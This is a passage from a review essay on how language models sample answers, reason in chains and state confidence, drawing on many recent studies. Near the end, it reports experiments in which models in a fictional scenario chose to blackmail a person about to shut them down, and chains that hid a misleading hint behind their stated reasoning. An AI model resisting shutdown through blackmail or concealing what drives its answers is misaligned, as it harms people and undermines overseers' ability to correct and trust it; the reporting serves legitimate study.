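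The same lack of variation appears in ordinary judgments. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate someone's ability after reading sentences with "even" or "only". People's ratings for the "only" sentences averaged 4.31 out of 5. Llama gave a 5 all 2,400 times, and on a subset of the sentences its ratings barely changed between temperatures of 0 and 2.

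### Giving the model a random number

A standard way to sample from any distribution is to draw a random number between 0 and 1 and pick the outcome assigned to that number. For the 70/30 target, a number below 0.7 means A and a higher one means B. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to use this procedure, every number it wrote was between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A.

The procedure works if the random number comes from outside the model. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) put a random number in the prompt and asked for a random choice from seven colours. Given 0.639, for example, Qwen3-32B multiplied it by seven to get 4.47 and correctly chose the fifth colour. All but the smallest Qwen3 models passed a statistical test of whether they chose the colours equally often. These models can therefore use a random number to draw from the right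 distribution, but they cannot produce the randomness themselves. Models that can run code can use it to generate random numbers, although Gu and colleagues found that some got the same number each time because the program always started from the same state.

### Do newer models do better?

Jang and colleagues repeated their main tests on five other models. The table shows each model's favourite number from 1 to 100 and its average distance over five targets:

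| Model | Favourite number | How often it chose that number | Distance when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 0.39 |

GPT-5.4 did best, giving 59 different numbers in 200 calls, whereas truly random draws would give about 87. The five newer models all came within 0.05 of every target when they listed 20 draws in one reply.

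Gu and colleagues showed how the failure could matter in practice. They told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker could not predict the choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected one of the servers only 0.1% of the time. An attacker who noticed this would succeed 99.9% of the time by attacking that server, compared with 75% against a random guard. Gemini 3.5 Flash did just as badly. These models came out before autumn 2026, so the results may not hold for the latest ones.

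Some habits differ between models, and others are common to several. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) reports that researchers can identify a model from the random numbers it produces. But in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026), two systems produced the same ticket most often, out of nearly 14 million possible tickets.

### Verbalized Sampling

If a model can describe a distribution, a user can ask for the description instead of a draw. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a prompt that does this for open-ended requests. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. A program or the user can then pick one at random according to those probabilities.

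Zhang and colleagues trace the lack of variety to the people who rate answers during training. Raters prefer typical text, even when it is no better. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, they tended to rate an answer as more helpful if an untuned model found it more probable. Among equally good answers, training on such ratings should give

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β,

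where α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text and β is how strongly the training keeps the model close to its earlier version. The researchers estimated α at 0.57. If β were 0.1, γ would be 6.7, and two jokes with old probabilities of 60 and 40% would end up with 94 and 6%.

Preference training can only be part of the explanation. Mistral lost much of its ability to sample even though its developers describe no preference training, and OLMo-2 got worse at sampling before its preference training began.

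According to Zhang and colleagues, a language model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but if asked for a distribution of jokes, it gives the most typical distribution, which is close to what it learned from text. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 to name American states with probabilities, the average probabilities over ten replies closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text, whereas direct requests kept producing California and Texas. In creative writing, asking for a distribution made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly.

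Verbalized Sampling may not depend on the probabilities it asks for. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) concludes that the method performs about as well as, or worse than, a prompt that just asks for all the answers. The method also requires a capable model. Arabi and colleagues found that their small Qwen2.5 model wrote probabilities that were as inaccurate as its draws.

A list with the right proportions doesn't show that a model has sampled either. Jang and colleagues found that the entries in GPT-4o's lists of 20 draws came in almost the same order every time, and that its lists of coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails. When they asked for a list with only one entry, GPT-4o went back to giving its usual answer. Anna arrives at 60% by counting the days she remembers, whereas GPT-4o seems to start from the percentages and arrange a list to match.

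### Training a model to sample

Arabi and colleagues trained a model to sample by rewarding answers that it gave too rarely. During training, the model answers the same request many times, and each answer gets a reward of

2 × (target probability of the answer − its share of the other answers).

They call this the *witness advantage*, after the "witness function", a statistical term for a function that shows where two distributions differ.

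Suppose the target is 70% heads and the model answers heads nine times and tails once. For each heads answer, eight of the other nine answers are also heads, so the reward is 2 × (0.7 − 0.89), or −0.38. For the tails answer, none of the others is tails, so the reward is 2 × (0.3 − 0), or 0.6. The training method then subtracts the average reward, −0.28, which leaves −0.10 for each heads answer and 0.88 for the tails answer. The model therefore becomes more likely to answer tails next time.

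Scoring the ten answers as a group would not work, because each would get the same reward and subtracting the average would leave zero. The witness advantage has a similar weakness. If all ten answers are heads, each gets −0.6, and the subtraction again leaves zero, so the model has nothing to learn from. The witness advantage would therefore be hard to use on a model that gives the same answer hundreds of times in a row, unless something else first made its answers vary.

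The outputs of the researchers' model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, varied enough for it to learn. When the target probability of heads was 0.5%, about an hour of training on one graphics processor reduced the model's probability from 67.8% to 4.1%. The next table shows the results for 100 targets from families of distributions not used in training. The distances exclude the error that even a perfect sampler would make with a limited number of draws. The other two columns show scores on standard tests of knowledge and instruction following.

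| Method | Distance | Knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.59 | 58% | 51% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 0.52 | 58% | 51% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.48 | 58% | 51% |
| Training directly on the target probabilities | 0.41 | 48% | 28% |
| Witness advantage | 0.38 | 58% | 53% |

A distance of 0.38 is still large, so the model learned only part of a general skill. It did better on simpler tasks. After training on survey answers and draws from urns of coloured balls, its distance on new questions of these kinds fell by 80 to 92%. The distance still fell by 56 to 69% when the prompt didn't state the probabilities and the model had to infer them, for example from a respondent's country. This case is closest to what a sampling account requires, because the model has to draw from its own estimate. The survey and urn training lowered the knowledge score by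 about two points, and nobody has shown that the method works on a large model.

### Do samples drift towards an ideal?

The answers a model favours may also depend on what is considered ideal. Psychologists have found that the first number that comes to people's minds often lies between what they consider average and what they consider ideal. In one study, people put the average time spent watching television at 3.4 hours a day and the ideal at 1.6, and the first number that came to mind averaged 2.9. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Exploring Value Biases* that language models' answers likewise combine a descriptive part (what is common) with a prescriptive part (what is ideal).

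In one experiment, GPT-4 gave the average, the ideal and "the first number that comes to mind" for 36 categories, such as lies told in a week. The first number was on the ideal side of the average in 24 of them, more than expected by chance. But most of the first numbers were close to 3, whatever the question. They averaged 3.7 for the calories a person consumes in a day and 3.2 for hours of sleep. A model that always answered 3 would have been on the ideal side in 26 categories, because the ideal was often zero and the average was usually above 3. The experiment is therefore better evidence that GPT-4 tends to answer with numbers near 3 than that its answers shift towards the ideal.

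Another of their experiments is more convincing. They invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 the weekly hours that 100 people spent on it, which averaged about 45. When the prompt described glubbing as healthy and gave higher grades to people who did more of it, the first number GPT-4 gave averaged 46.7. When less glubbing was better, the average was 36.5. Random grades had no clear effect. GPT-4 may have answered partly as if asked for advice, since the healthy version included a statement that doctors recommend as much glubbing as possible.

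*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the paper, reports the same drift in areas such as public health and economic trends. If the drift is general, even a model whose answers varied could give a biased picture of how common things are. The drift might not match people's, though. Across the everyday categories in the 2024 version, the size of the drift in GPT-4 was unrelated to its size in people.

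### How people and models fail to be random

People have favourite numbers too. Ansari cites a set of studies in which 28% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Seven was also the most common choice from 1 to 10 in 28 of Ansari's 33 tests of tuned models. GPT-4o's 97% is far more extreme, though the two percentages are not quite comparable, because each person answered once, while GPT-4o answered the same question 200 times with no memory of its earlier answers.

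People and language models differ more clearly when they produce a sequence of samples. When people name random heights, the frequencies are roughly right, but each height depends on the one before. A model asked in separate conversations gives independent answers, but with the wrong frequencies. A long enough sequence from a person therefore approximates the distribution, while more answers from the model only give a more precise estimate of the wrong one.

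Models behave more like people when they can see their earlier answers. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for random digits and included all its previous digits in the prompt. It chose digits much more evenly, but avoided those it had recently given. People also avoid repeats, but they tend to move to a nearby number, while Gemini tended to jump to a distant one.

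## Does a written chain of reasoning work like a simulated trajectory?

If a language model's chain of reasoning is like one of the falls Anna imagines when she judges a tower of blocks, it is a single sample. The model can take different steps to different answers on the same question, so we need many chains to see how uncertain it is.

### Ten chains and a vote

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues used this variation to get better answers with a method they called *self-consistency*. According to *Thinking Short and Right Over Thinking Long* (2025), the model writes several chains independently, and the method selects the most frequent final answer. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) mentions variants that stop early once the answers so far agree, similar to how the Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler describes people stopping when one answer is far enough ahead.

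Suppose a model writes ten chains for a physics problem. Six end with 12, three with 15 and one with 20, so self-consistency gives 12. The 60% share estimates how often the model would answer 12 with the same prompt and temperature. With only ten chains, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 31% to 83%. The winning answer's share also tends to be too high, because that answer is picked for having the largest share in the sample. If the model gave three answers equally often, each would have a true share of one third, but the winner would always get at least four of the ten votes.

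The 60% estimates how often the network answers 12, not how likely 12 is to be correct. All ten chains come from the same network, so one misconception can lead most of them to the same wrong answer. If a question has two possible answers and each chain is right 60% of the time, the majority of 11 chains is right 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 chains 98%. But if each chain is right only 40% of the time, these figures fall to 25% and 2%. Vote shares might still be calibrated over many questions, but researchers can only find out by checking them against the correct answers.

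### Restarting a chain in the middle

Complete chains don't show where they diverged, so researchers can cut a chain at some point and have the model continue from there many times. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this with GPT-3.5 on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At every position in a chain, they generated 30 continuations from each alternative token with a probability of at least 5%. They then weighted the final answers by the probabilities of the alternatives to get a distribution of answers for each position. This took about a million tokens per question.

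In one question, the model had to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. At first, the most likely answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. But when the chain reached the actress's name, the model wrote "Mia", and almost every continuation from there ended with Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. The model's confidence was about 40% when measured at the start of the chain and about 100% at the end.

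Sudden changes like this occurred in 27 to 43% of the questions on mathematics and general knowledge, and in 63% of the puzzles that involved joining the last letters of names. They occurred in only 7% of the stories and in none of the coin-flip puzzles. Some happened at tokens that look unimportant, such as an opening bracket.

With 30 continuations, an estimate near 50% is typically off by about nine percentage points, so some apparent jumps are noise. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with two small open models, using 200 continuations on 100 questions and 1,000 on two of those questions. With more continuations, the answer distribution became smooth except for a few sharp changes. GPT-3.5's chains were therefore probably less erratic than they appeared, but some single tokens do determine the answer.

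Cutting the chain after each sentence and making the model answer immediately takes less computation. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) did this with three open models on problems in mathematics, logic and science. Usually one sentence produced most of the rise in the model's confidence. In gpt-oss-20b's chains for one set of mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This decisive sentence came 13 to 23% of the way through the chain for Gemma 4 and 43 to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, and later sentences hardly changed the answer. The researchers left out questions that the models could answer correctly without reasoning, and chains that raised confidence only a little, so the results may not hold for all reasoning.

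In written arithmetic, by contrast, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that models could reliably give the right answer only near the end of the chain. A model halfway through a long multiplication may be unable to state the product even if almost every continuation would reach the same number. An immediate answer shows what the model can work out from the text so far, so researchers have to let the chain continue if they want to measure how uncertain the outcome is.

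### Why one chain looks too certain

The probability that a model gives an answer is an average over all the chains it might write:

P(answer) = Σ P(chain) × P(answer | chain).

In the physics example, each chain might end by giving its own answer a probability of nearly 100%. Averaged over the ten chains, the probabilities are 60, 30 and 10%. But someone who reads the token probabilities at the end of one chain will see near certainty, even if that chain is the only one that ended with 20.

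*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) found this problem in open models that answer questions about images. In one case, a model answered 3 inches when the correct answer was 2, and its confidence in the wrong answer rose sharply as its reasoning approached that answer. Reasoning usually made the models more accurate, but it made their answer-token probabilities worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among ten chains remained a good guide to whether an answer was right, and often became a better one.

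### Does longer reasoning improve confidence?

A model can also state its confidence by writing a probability or hedge about its own answer. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six models trained to reason at length with similar models that were not. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On a set of trivia questions, for example, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5 was right about as often as the ordinary version (73% against 72%), but the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 4 percentage points instead of 13.

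To find out which part of the reasoning helped, the researchers removed different kinds of text from this model's chains and asked for its answer and confidence again:

| Chain | Gap on trivia questions | Gap on harder factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4 points | 20 points |
| Without the passage assessing its own confidence | 6 points | 19 points |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 11 points | 26 points |
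| Without alternatives and backtracking | 16 points | 34 points |
| No chain at all | 15 points | 36 points |

A chain that argued for only one answer was about as bad for calibration as no chain. Without hedges, the model was too confident overall, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. This agrees with *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which examined 15,282 chains from 15 models and found that written admissions of uncertainty often did not predict whether the answer was right.

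Making a reasoning model continue for longer did not reliably improve its calibration, and other studies found that it can make calibration worse. In *Don't Think Twice!* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted how confident climate experts were in various statements. Its predictions were 6 points too high without reasoning and 21 points too high when it could use 384 tokens to reason. Predicting experts' confidence is a different task from judging its own answers, though. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that deeper reasoning made models more confident on questions they always got wrong. That test leaves out the questions where greater confidence would have been justified.

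Results for newer models are also mixed. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after they solved problems. Their confidence was often better calibrated afterward, but on logic problems Claude's average calibration gap grew from 34 to 47 points.

The most plausible explanation is that reasoning helps when it raises other possible answers and hurts when it only adds support for the first one. In an example from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), gpt-oss-20b began by expressing uncertainty, then invented details that supported a wrong answer and became more confident. But on problems with many correct solutions, where a model has to keep looking for more, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning reduced overconfidence. A chain's length is a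 poor measure of how many possibilities it covers, which may also explain why Potash found no link between longer reasoning and coherence.

### Uncertainty over an agent's many steps

An AI agent acts in many steps, such as searching the web or running code, and sees the result of each one before choosing the next. Small risks add up over a long task. If each step independently succeeds 98% of the time and no mistake can be repaired, an agent will complete a 50-step task correctly only 36% of the time.

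Steps are rarely independent, however. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, illustrate this with two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But if both succeed when the same coin lands heads, the chance is 50%, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. In general, the probability that both succeed is

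p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the steps' success rates and ρ is the correlation between them. An agent can therefore be perfectly calibrated about every step and still be wrong about the whole task.

Lin and colleagues tested two small open models on simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps. They counted a step as a mistake if it took the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of individual steps implied that Qwen3.5-9B would get through 20 steps without a mistake 49% of the time, but it actually did so 62% of the time, because mistakes tended to occur in the same runs. At each step, the agents also stated how likely they were to complete the task:

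| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 51% | 32% |
| Stated chance of success, first ten steps | 12 points too low | 30 points too high |
| Stated chance of success, last ten steps | 42 points too high | 83 points too high |
| Confidence in the action that was the first mistake | 86% | 84% |
| Tasks completed after at least one mistake | 10% | 8% |

Part of the late overconfidence arises because successful runs tend to finish early, so most runs that last beyond 40 steps will fail. An agent that never changed its estimate would therefore become overconfident as the run went on. A simple formula based only on the step number predicted success better than either agent's stated probability. The agents could often undo the effects of a first mistake, but they seldom had enough steps left to finish.

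A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also overconfident when it searched for answers to 300 factual questions. Its stated chance of success was about 25 percentage points too high early on and 61 points too high late, though the late figure is based on only 13 observations. On these short tasks, its stated probability distinguished successes from failures better than the step number did, so results from one kind of task may not apply to another.

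### How close is the analogy?

A chain of reasoning and an imagined trajectory usually represent different things. When Anna imagines a tower falling, each step is a moment in the fall. The steps in a chain are mostly parts of an argument or calculation, and answering a question about an actress's date of birth involves no sequence of events to simulate. A chain about tomorrow's weather might describe an approaching front hour by hour, but it could also be an argument based on how often it rains in May.

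The randomness in a chain of reasoning also comes from sampling tokens, not from uncertainty about the starting position as in a simulated trajectory. The closest human parallel may be Collins and colleagues' account of how people judge new board games, in which people imagine each move by picking at random, with better moves more likely. But that account assumes that people keep track of the board and follow the rules, and a chain of reasoning is not guaranteed to stay consistent in this way.

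A single chain can pass through several answers, whereas an imagined fall has one outcome. Scalena and colleagues found that many of gpt-oss-20b's mathematics chains reached one or more other answers before the final one, and that the model gave these temporary answers an average probability of 69%. Such chains were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. Two chains for the same problem typically shared about 70% of their temporary answers. A chain like this resembles a whole deliberation more than a single mental sample, so it would be misleading to compare ten chains with the three to seven runs that people seem to imagine.

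The analogy is better for how steps depend on one another. When people predict the path of a bouncing ball, small errors add up along the way, and errors carry forward in a chain too. When Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers in the text up to the decisive sentence, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of cases, compared with 95% when they altered numbers only after that sentence. A chain can include a correction of an earlier mistake, which a simulated ball's path cannot, but *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that later steps tend to build on a serious early error. In their 2024 paper, Bigelow and colleagues suggest that a person who accidentally says Billy woke up in a "hole" instead of a "hotel" will probably correct the word, whereas a language model might continue with a story about a hole.

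Finally, the text of a chain may not show what led to the answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as that a professor favoured a certain answer. They selected 40 chains that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then copied the beginning of each into a prompt without the hint and generated 100 continuations. The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The written steps influenced the answer, but a reader could not have learned from them why they pointed to the hinted answer.

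Reasons that do appear in the text may have little effect on the model's decision. Macar and colleagues also studied chains from a fictional scenario in which models decided to blackmail someone who was about to shut them down. Removing sentences about self-preservation, and any later sentences that repeated the idea, hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan mattered more.

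These experiments also show that it is hard to test whether a model bases its answer on the outcomes it writes down. When Macar and colleagues inserted their own sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns, the models' decisions changed little. Sentences with similar meanings that the models themselves had generated at the same point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. An experimenter who rewrites the imagined outcomes in a chain by hand could therefore wrongly conclude that they don't matter.

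## Does a model's stated confidence match the spread of its own answers?

Anna's estimate of a 60% chance of rain comes from her mental samples, in which three days out of five were wet. If a language model's stated confidence came from sampling in the same way, it should match how often the model gives each answer. A model that gives an answer in 70 of 100 conversations should state about 70% confidence in that answer.

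### Three measures for one answer

Suppose someone asks a model who Australia's first prime minister was and how sure it is, in 20 separate conversations. The correct answer is Edmund Barton. The model replies:

| Answer | Times given | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Edmund Barton | 6 | 95% |
| Sir Edmund Barton | 5 | 95% |
| Barton | 3 | 95% |
| Alfred Deakin | 4 | 90% |
| Andrew Fisher | 2 | 90% |

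The *token probability* of an answer is the probability that the model writes exactly those tokens. If the model begins with "Edmund" with probability 0.32 and then continues with "Barton" with probability 0.94, the token probability of "Edmund Barton" is 0.30. The model names Barton more often than this, because it can also write his name in other ways.

*Agreement* is the share of answers that mean the same thing. Fourteen of the 20 answers name Barton, so agreement is 70%. *Semantic entropy*, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, also groups answers by meaning, but it measures how spread out they are over all the groups:

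semantic entropy = −Σ p(group) × ln p(group).

If 70% of a model's answers share one meaning, 20% share a second and 10% share a third, the entropy across meanings is 0.80, using natural logarithms. It would be zero if all the answers meant the same thing. Counting each wording separately would treat the answers as naming five different people and give an entropy of 1.54. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a second model compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other.

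The model states 95% confidence in Barton, far above the 70% agreement among its answers. A small sample would not explain this gap. On average, 70% of samples name Barton, and the Bayesian sampler with five samples and b = 1 would state 64% on average and never more than 86%. The exception is a model that treats the answer it has just given as its only sample. It would be 100% confident in every answer, so its stated confidence would give no information about the spread of its answers.

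### Consistent mistakes

High agreement does not make an answer correct, as with votes among chains of reasoning. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that students on a graduate course had collected from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 per question. On difficult science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and its most frequent answer was wrong in 48% of those. Answers from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less (82% on average, against 89%) but were correct about as often.

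Some of this agreement came from the order of the answer options. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), shuffling the options reduced the accuracy of the most frequent answer from 50% to 29%, so the models were partly choosing a position on the list. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but Ding found similar overconfidence in a smaller check that included Claude Opus 4.7. The smaller Claude models also chose the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than would happen by chance, so using a second company's model is a less independent check than it seems.

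Semantic entropy also fails to detect errors that a model repeats consistently. Researchers often test a confidence measure by picking one right and one wrong answer at random and checking whether the right one gets the higher confidence. Guessing would succeed in 50% of pairs. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* describes a 2025 study, *Too Consistent to Detect*, in which semantic entropy succeeded in 88% of pairs when the model's wrong answers varied, but in only 46% when all 15 of its answers to a question contained the same error.

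That failure is almost inevitable, since unanimous answers have an entropy of zero whether they are right or wrong. The frequency of such errors matters more, and the 2025 study found them at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones. The 2026 paper reports that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent. In *The Confidence Manifold*, semantic entropy succeeded in 58% of pairs on questions about common misconceptions.

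A model's stated confidence can match the spread of its answers without being calibrated. Suppose a model gives the same answer every time it is asked a given question, and 60% of its answers across a set of questions are correct. Its stated confidence would have to be 100% to match the spread but 60% to be calibrated.

### Describing fifty answers in one

A percentage describes only one answer, but a model could also say what else it might have answered. Researchers at Apple tested this with a measure they first published in 2025. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026), in *SelfReflect*, score a model's written summary of its possible answers as follows:

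1. The model answers a question 50 times.
2. The same model writes a summary, such as "Probably Edmund Barton, but it could be Alfred Deakin."
3. A program takes a new answer from the model and hides one word, as in "Australia's first prime minister was Mr ___."
4. A second model predicts the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers.
5. The score is the distance between the two sets of predicted probabilities, averaged over many words, answers and questions.

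A perfect summary would score zero, because it would be as useful for predicting new answers as the 50 answers themselves. If the summary gave Barton as the certain answer, the second model might give "Barton" a probability of 99% after reading the summary but only 70% after reading the answers. When one summary was complete and another left out some possibilities or details, the measure gave the better score to the complete one 93% of the time. It also agreed with the majority of human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with one another.

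Kirchhof and colleagues tested 20 models on factual questions. They compared the summaries with a simple baseline, in which the model just gave its most likely answer. The table shows scores for four of the models, multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better):

| Model | Most likely answer only | Summary | Summary after reasoning | Summary after seeing 20 of its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
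| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |

Models usually scored worse when asked for a summary than when they gave a single answer, and worse still when they reasoned first. Four models trained to reason did no better. But when the researchers showed the models their own answers, the summaries improved in nearly every case. Qwen2.5 72B's summaries were then about as good as those people wrote from the same kind of list (88 against 90 on one set of questions). The models could therefore describe a set of answers well when they were shown it, but could not describe their answer distribution without first sampling from it.

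The researchers also checked whether Qwen2.5 72B's summaries named more than one answer when its answers really varied:

| | Summary named one answer | Summary named several |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers agreed | 18% of questions | 36% |
| The model's answers varied | 7% | 39% |

Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the summaries expressed certainty or uncertainty almost regardless of how much the model's answers varied. The relationship was weak, with summaries naming several answers 85% of the time when the answers varied and 67% of the time when they agreed. The prompt had asked the model to think about possible answers, which probably explains why it listed so many, but it often listed answers it hardly ever gave.

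Training a Qwen3 model on 10,000 good summaries improved its results on the training questions but not on new ones, so the model had probably memorised particular summaries.

These results are evidence against the idea that models use internal samples when they describe their uncertainty. If a model had such samples and could use them, showing it a list of its answers should not have helped so much. However, the models tested are no longer recent, and the test covers written summaries rather than percentages.

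### Do reasoning models match the spread better?

Later work uses a simpler score for whether a model's wording fits its uncertainty. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) defines it as

1 − average of |how certain a sentence sounds − the model's internal confidence in it|,

where the average runs over the sentences in a reply. Researchers can use agreement as the measure of internal confidence. If "I'm nearly certain it was Edmund Barton" sounds 95% certain and agreement is 70%, the score is 0.75. A model that always sounded certain would score well on questions that it always answers the same way, so the researchers also use a version that takes account of how confident the model is internally.

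*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied this approach to seven reasoning models and found that training a model to reason did not by itself make its wording match its internal confidence better. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models were better calibrated, but they compared stated confidence with accuracy. A model can get better at predicting whether it is right without getting better at describing how much its answers vary.

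The study also measured internal confidence in three ways, which gave different results for the same text, so a model may have no single internal confidence for its stated confidence to match.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 models and Gemini 3 Flash are well calibrated on graduate-level science questions and school mathematics. Their average stated confidence also stayed about the same when the researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer. That is a good sign, because a higher penalty doesn't make a mistake more likely. But neither result shows whether the models' confidence follows the spread of their answers.

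### Which measure best predicts a correct answer?

Early studies disagreed about this. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether their own proposed answers were true and read off the probability of the token "True". According to *Not One Belief* (2026), they found these probabilities fairly well calibrated for large models on many tasks. The same year, Stephanie Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state calibrated confidence in words.

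Katherine Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that assistants' stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated answers. Miao Xiong and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that agreement among repeated answers was the better guide. Ni and colleagues found that token probability did better on less common questions.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found one reason such comparisons can disagree. They tested five open models on each of four sets of questions. For each question, they kept the model's answer and stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. They averaged the probabilities over the tokens so that long answers were not at a disadvantage.

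Token probability ranked a right answer above a wrong one in 57% of pairs when the text was just the question, and in 76% when it was the full prompt that had produced the answer. Stated confidence scored 70%, so it looked better than token probability in the first case and worse in the second. The choice of text clearly changed which measure was more accurate in eight of the 20 combinations.

The instruction in the prompt caused most of this difference. After a bare question, a model might begin "The first prime minister was", which makes "Edmund" an unlikely first word even if the model always goes on to name Edmund Barton. An instruction to give only a short answer removes this problem. The average token probability rose from 0.15 with the bare question to 0.73 with the full prompt, although the answers were the same.

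Other recent comparisons don't clearly show which measure is better. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence ranked answers correctly in 96% and 94% of pairs, compared with 77% and 79% for agreement with three further answers. However, the two models together made only 17 errors, and three further answers are too few to measure agreement precisely. In a test on 50 science questions, Ding found that agreement did slightly better than stated confidence, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

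### Ninety-five per cent sure

Small models often state high confidence even when they are mostly wrong. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with ten options. The models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the probability they gave to the token for their chosen option:

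| Model | Accuracy | Calibration gap, token probability | Calibration gap, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16% | 50 points | 78 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26% | 32 points | 67 points |
| Phi-4 mini | 29% | 19 points | 61 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23% | 9 points | 63 points |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 13 points | 71 points |

The models must have stated an average confidence of about 85 to 98%. If they had based it on several sampled options, it would have been close to the token probabilities. On four easier sets of questions, stated confidence was about as well calibrated as token probability, and sometimes better. This is consistent with a model stating high confidence on every question, which is roughly right when the questions are easy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) likewise reports that instruction-tuned models of about this size state nearly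 the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

Larger models also give the same few confidence values most of the time. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models for their confidence from 0 to 100. The three most common values made up 78 to 92% of each model's replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions but was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95, its most common value, on 42% of questions and was right on 85% of those.

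A preference for certain numbers would not by itself rule out sampling, since a model that counted five samples could give only six answers, all multiples of 20%. But a raw count needs at least 20 samples to come to exactly 95%. The models also kept to round numbers when Dai and Wang used unusual scales such as 0 to 73, and their replies still bunched near the top when the bottom of the scale was raised from 0 to 60. If the models had counted samples and converted the fraction to the scale, their answers would have moved with the scale.

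This makes learned phrasing the more likely source of the numbers. The numbers still contain some information, because the models in this study usually stated higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. A model could not make that distinction if it treated its own answer as its only sample.

### What models mean by "possible"

Models more often express doubt in words, which they may not use the way people do. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, took 115 expressions from studies in which people had given them numerical values, such as 50% for "toss-up" and 99% for "definite". They then asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to answer questions using such expressions.

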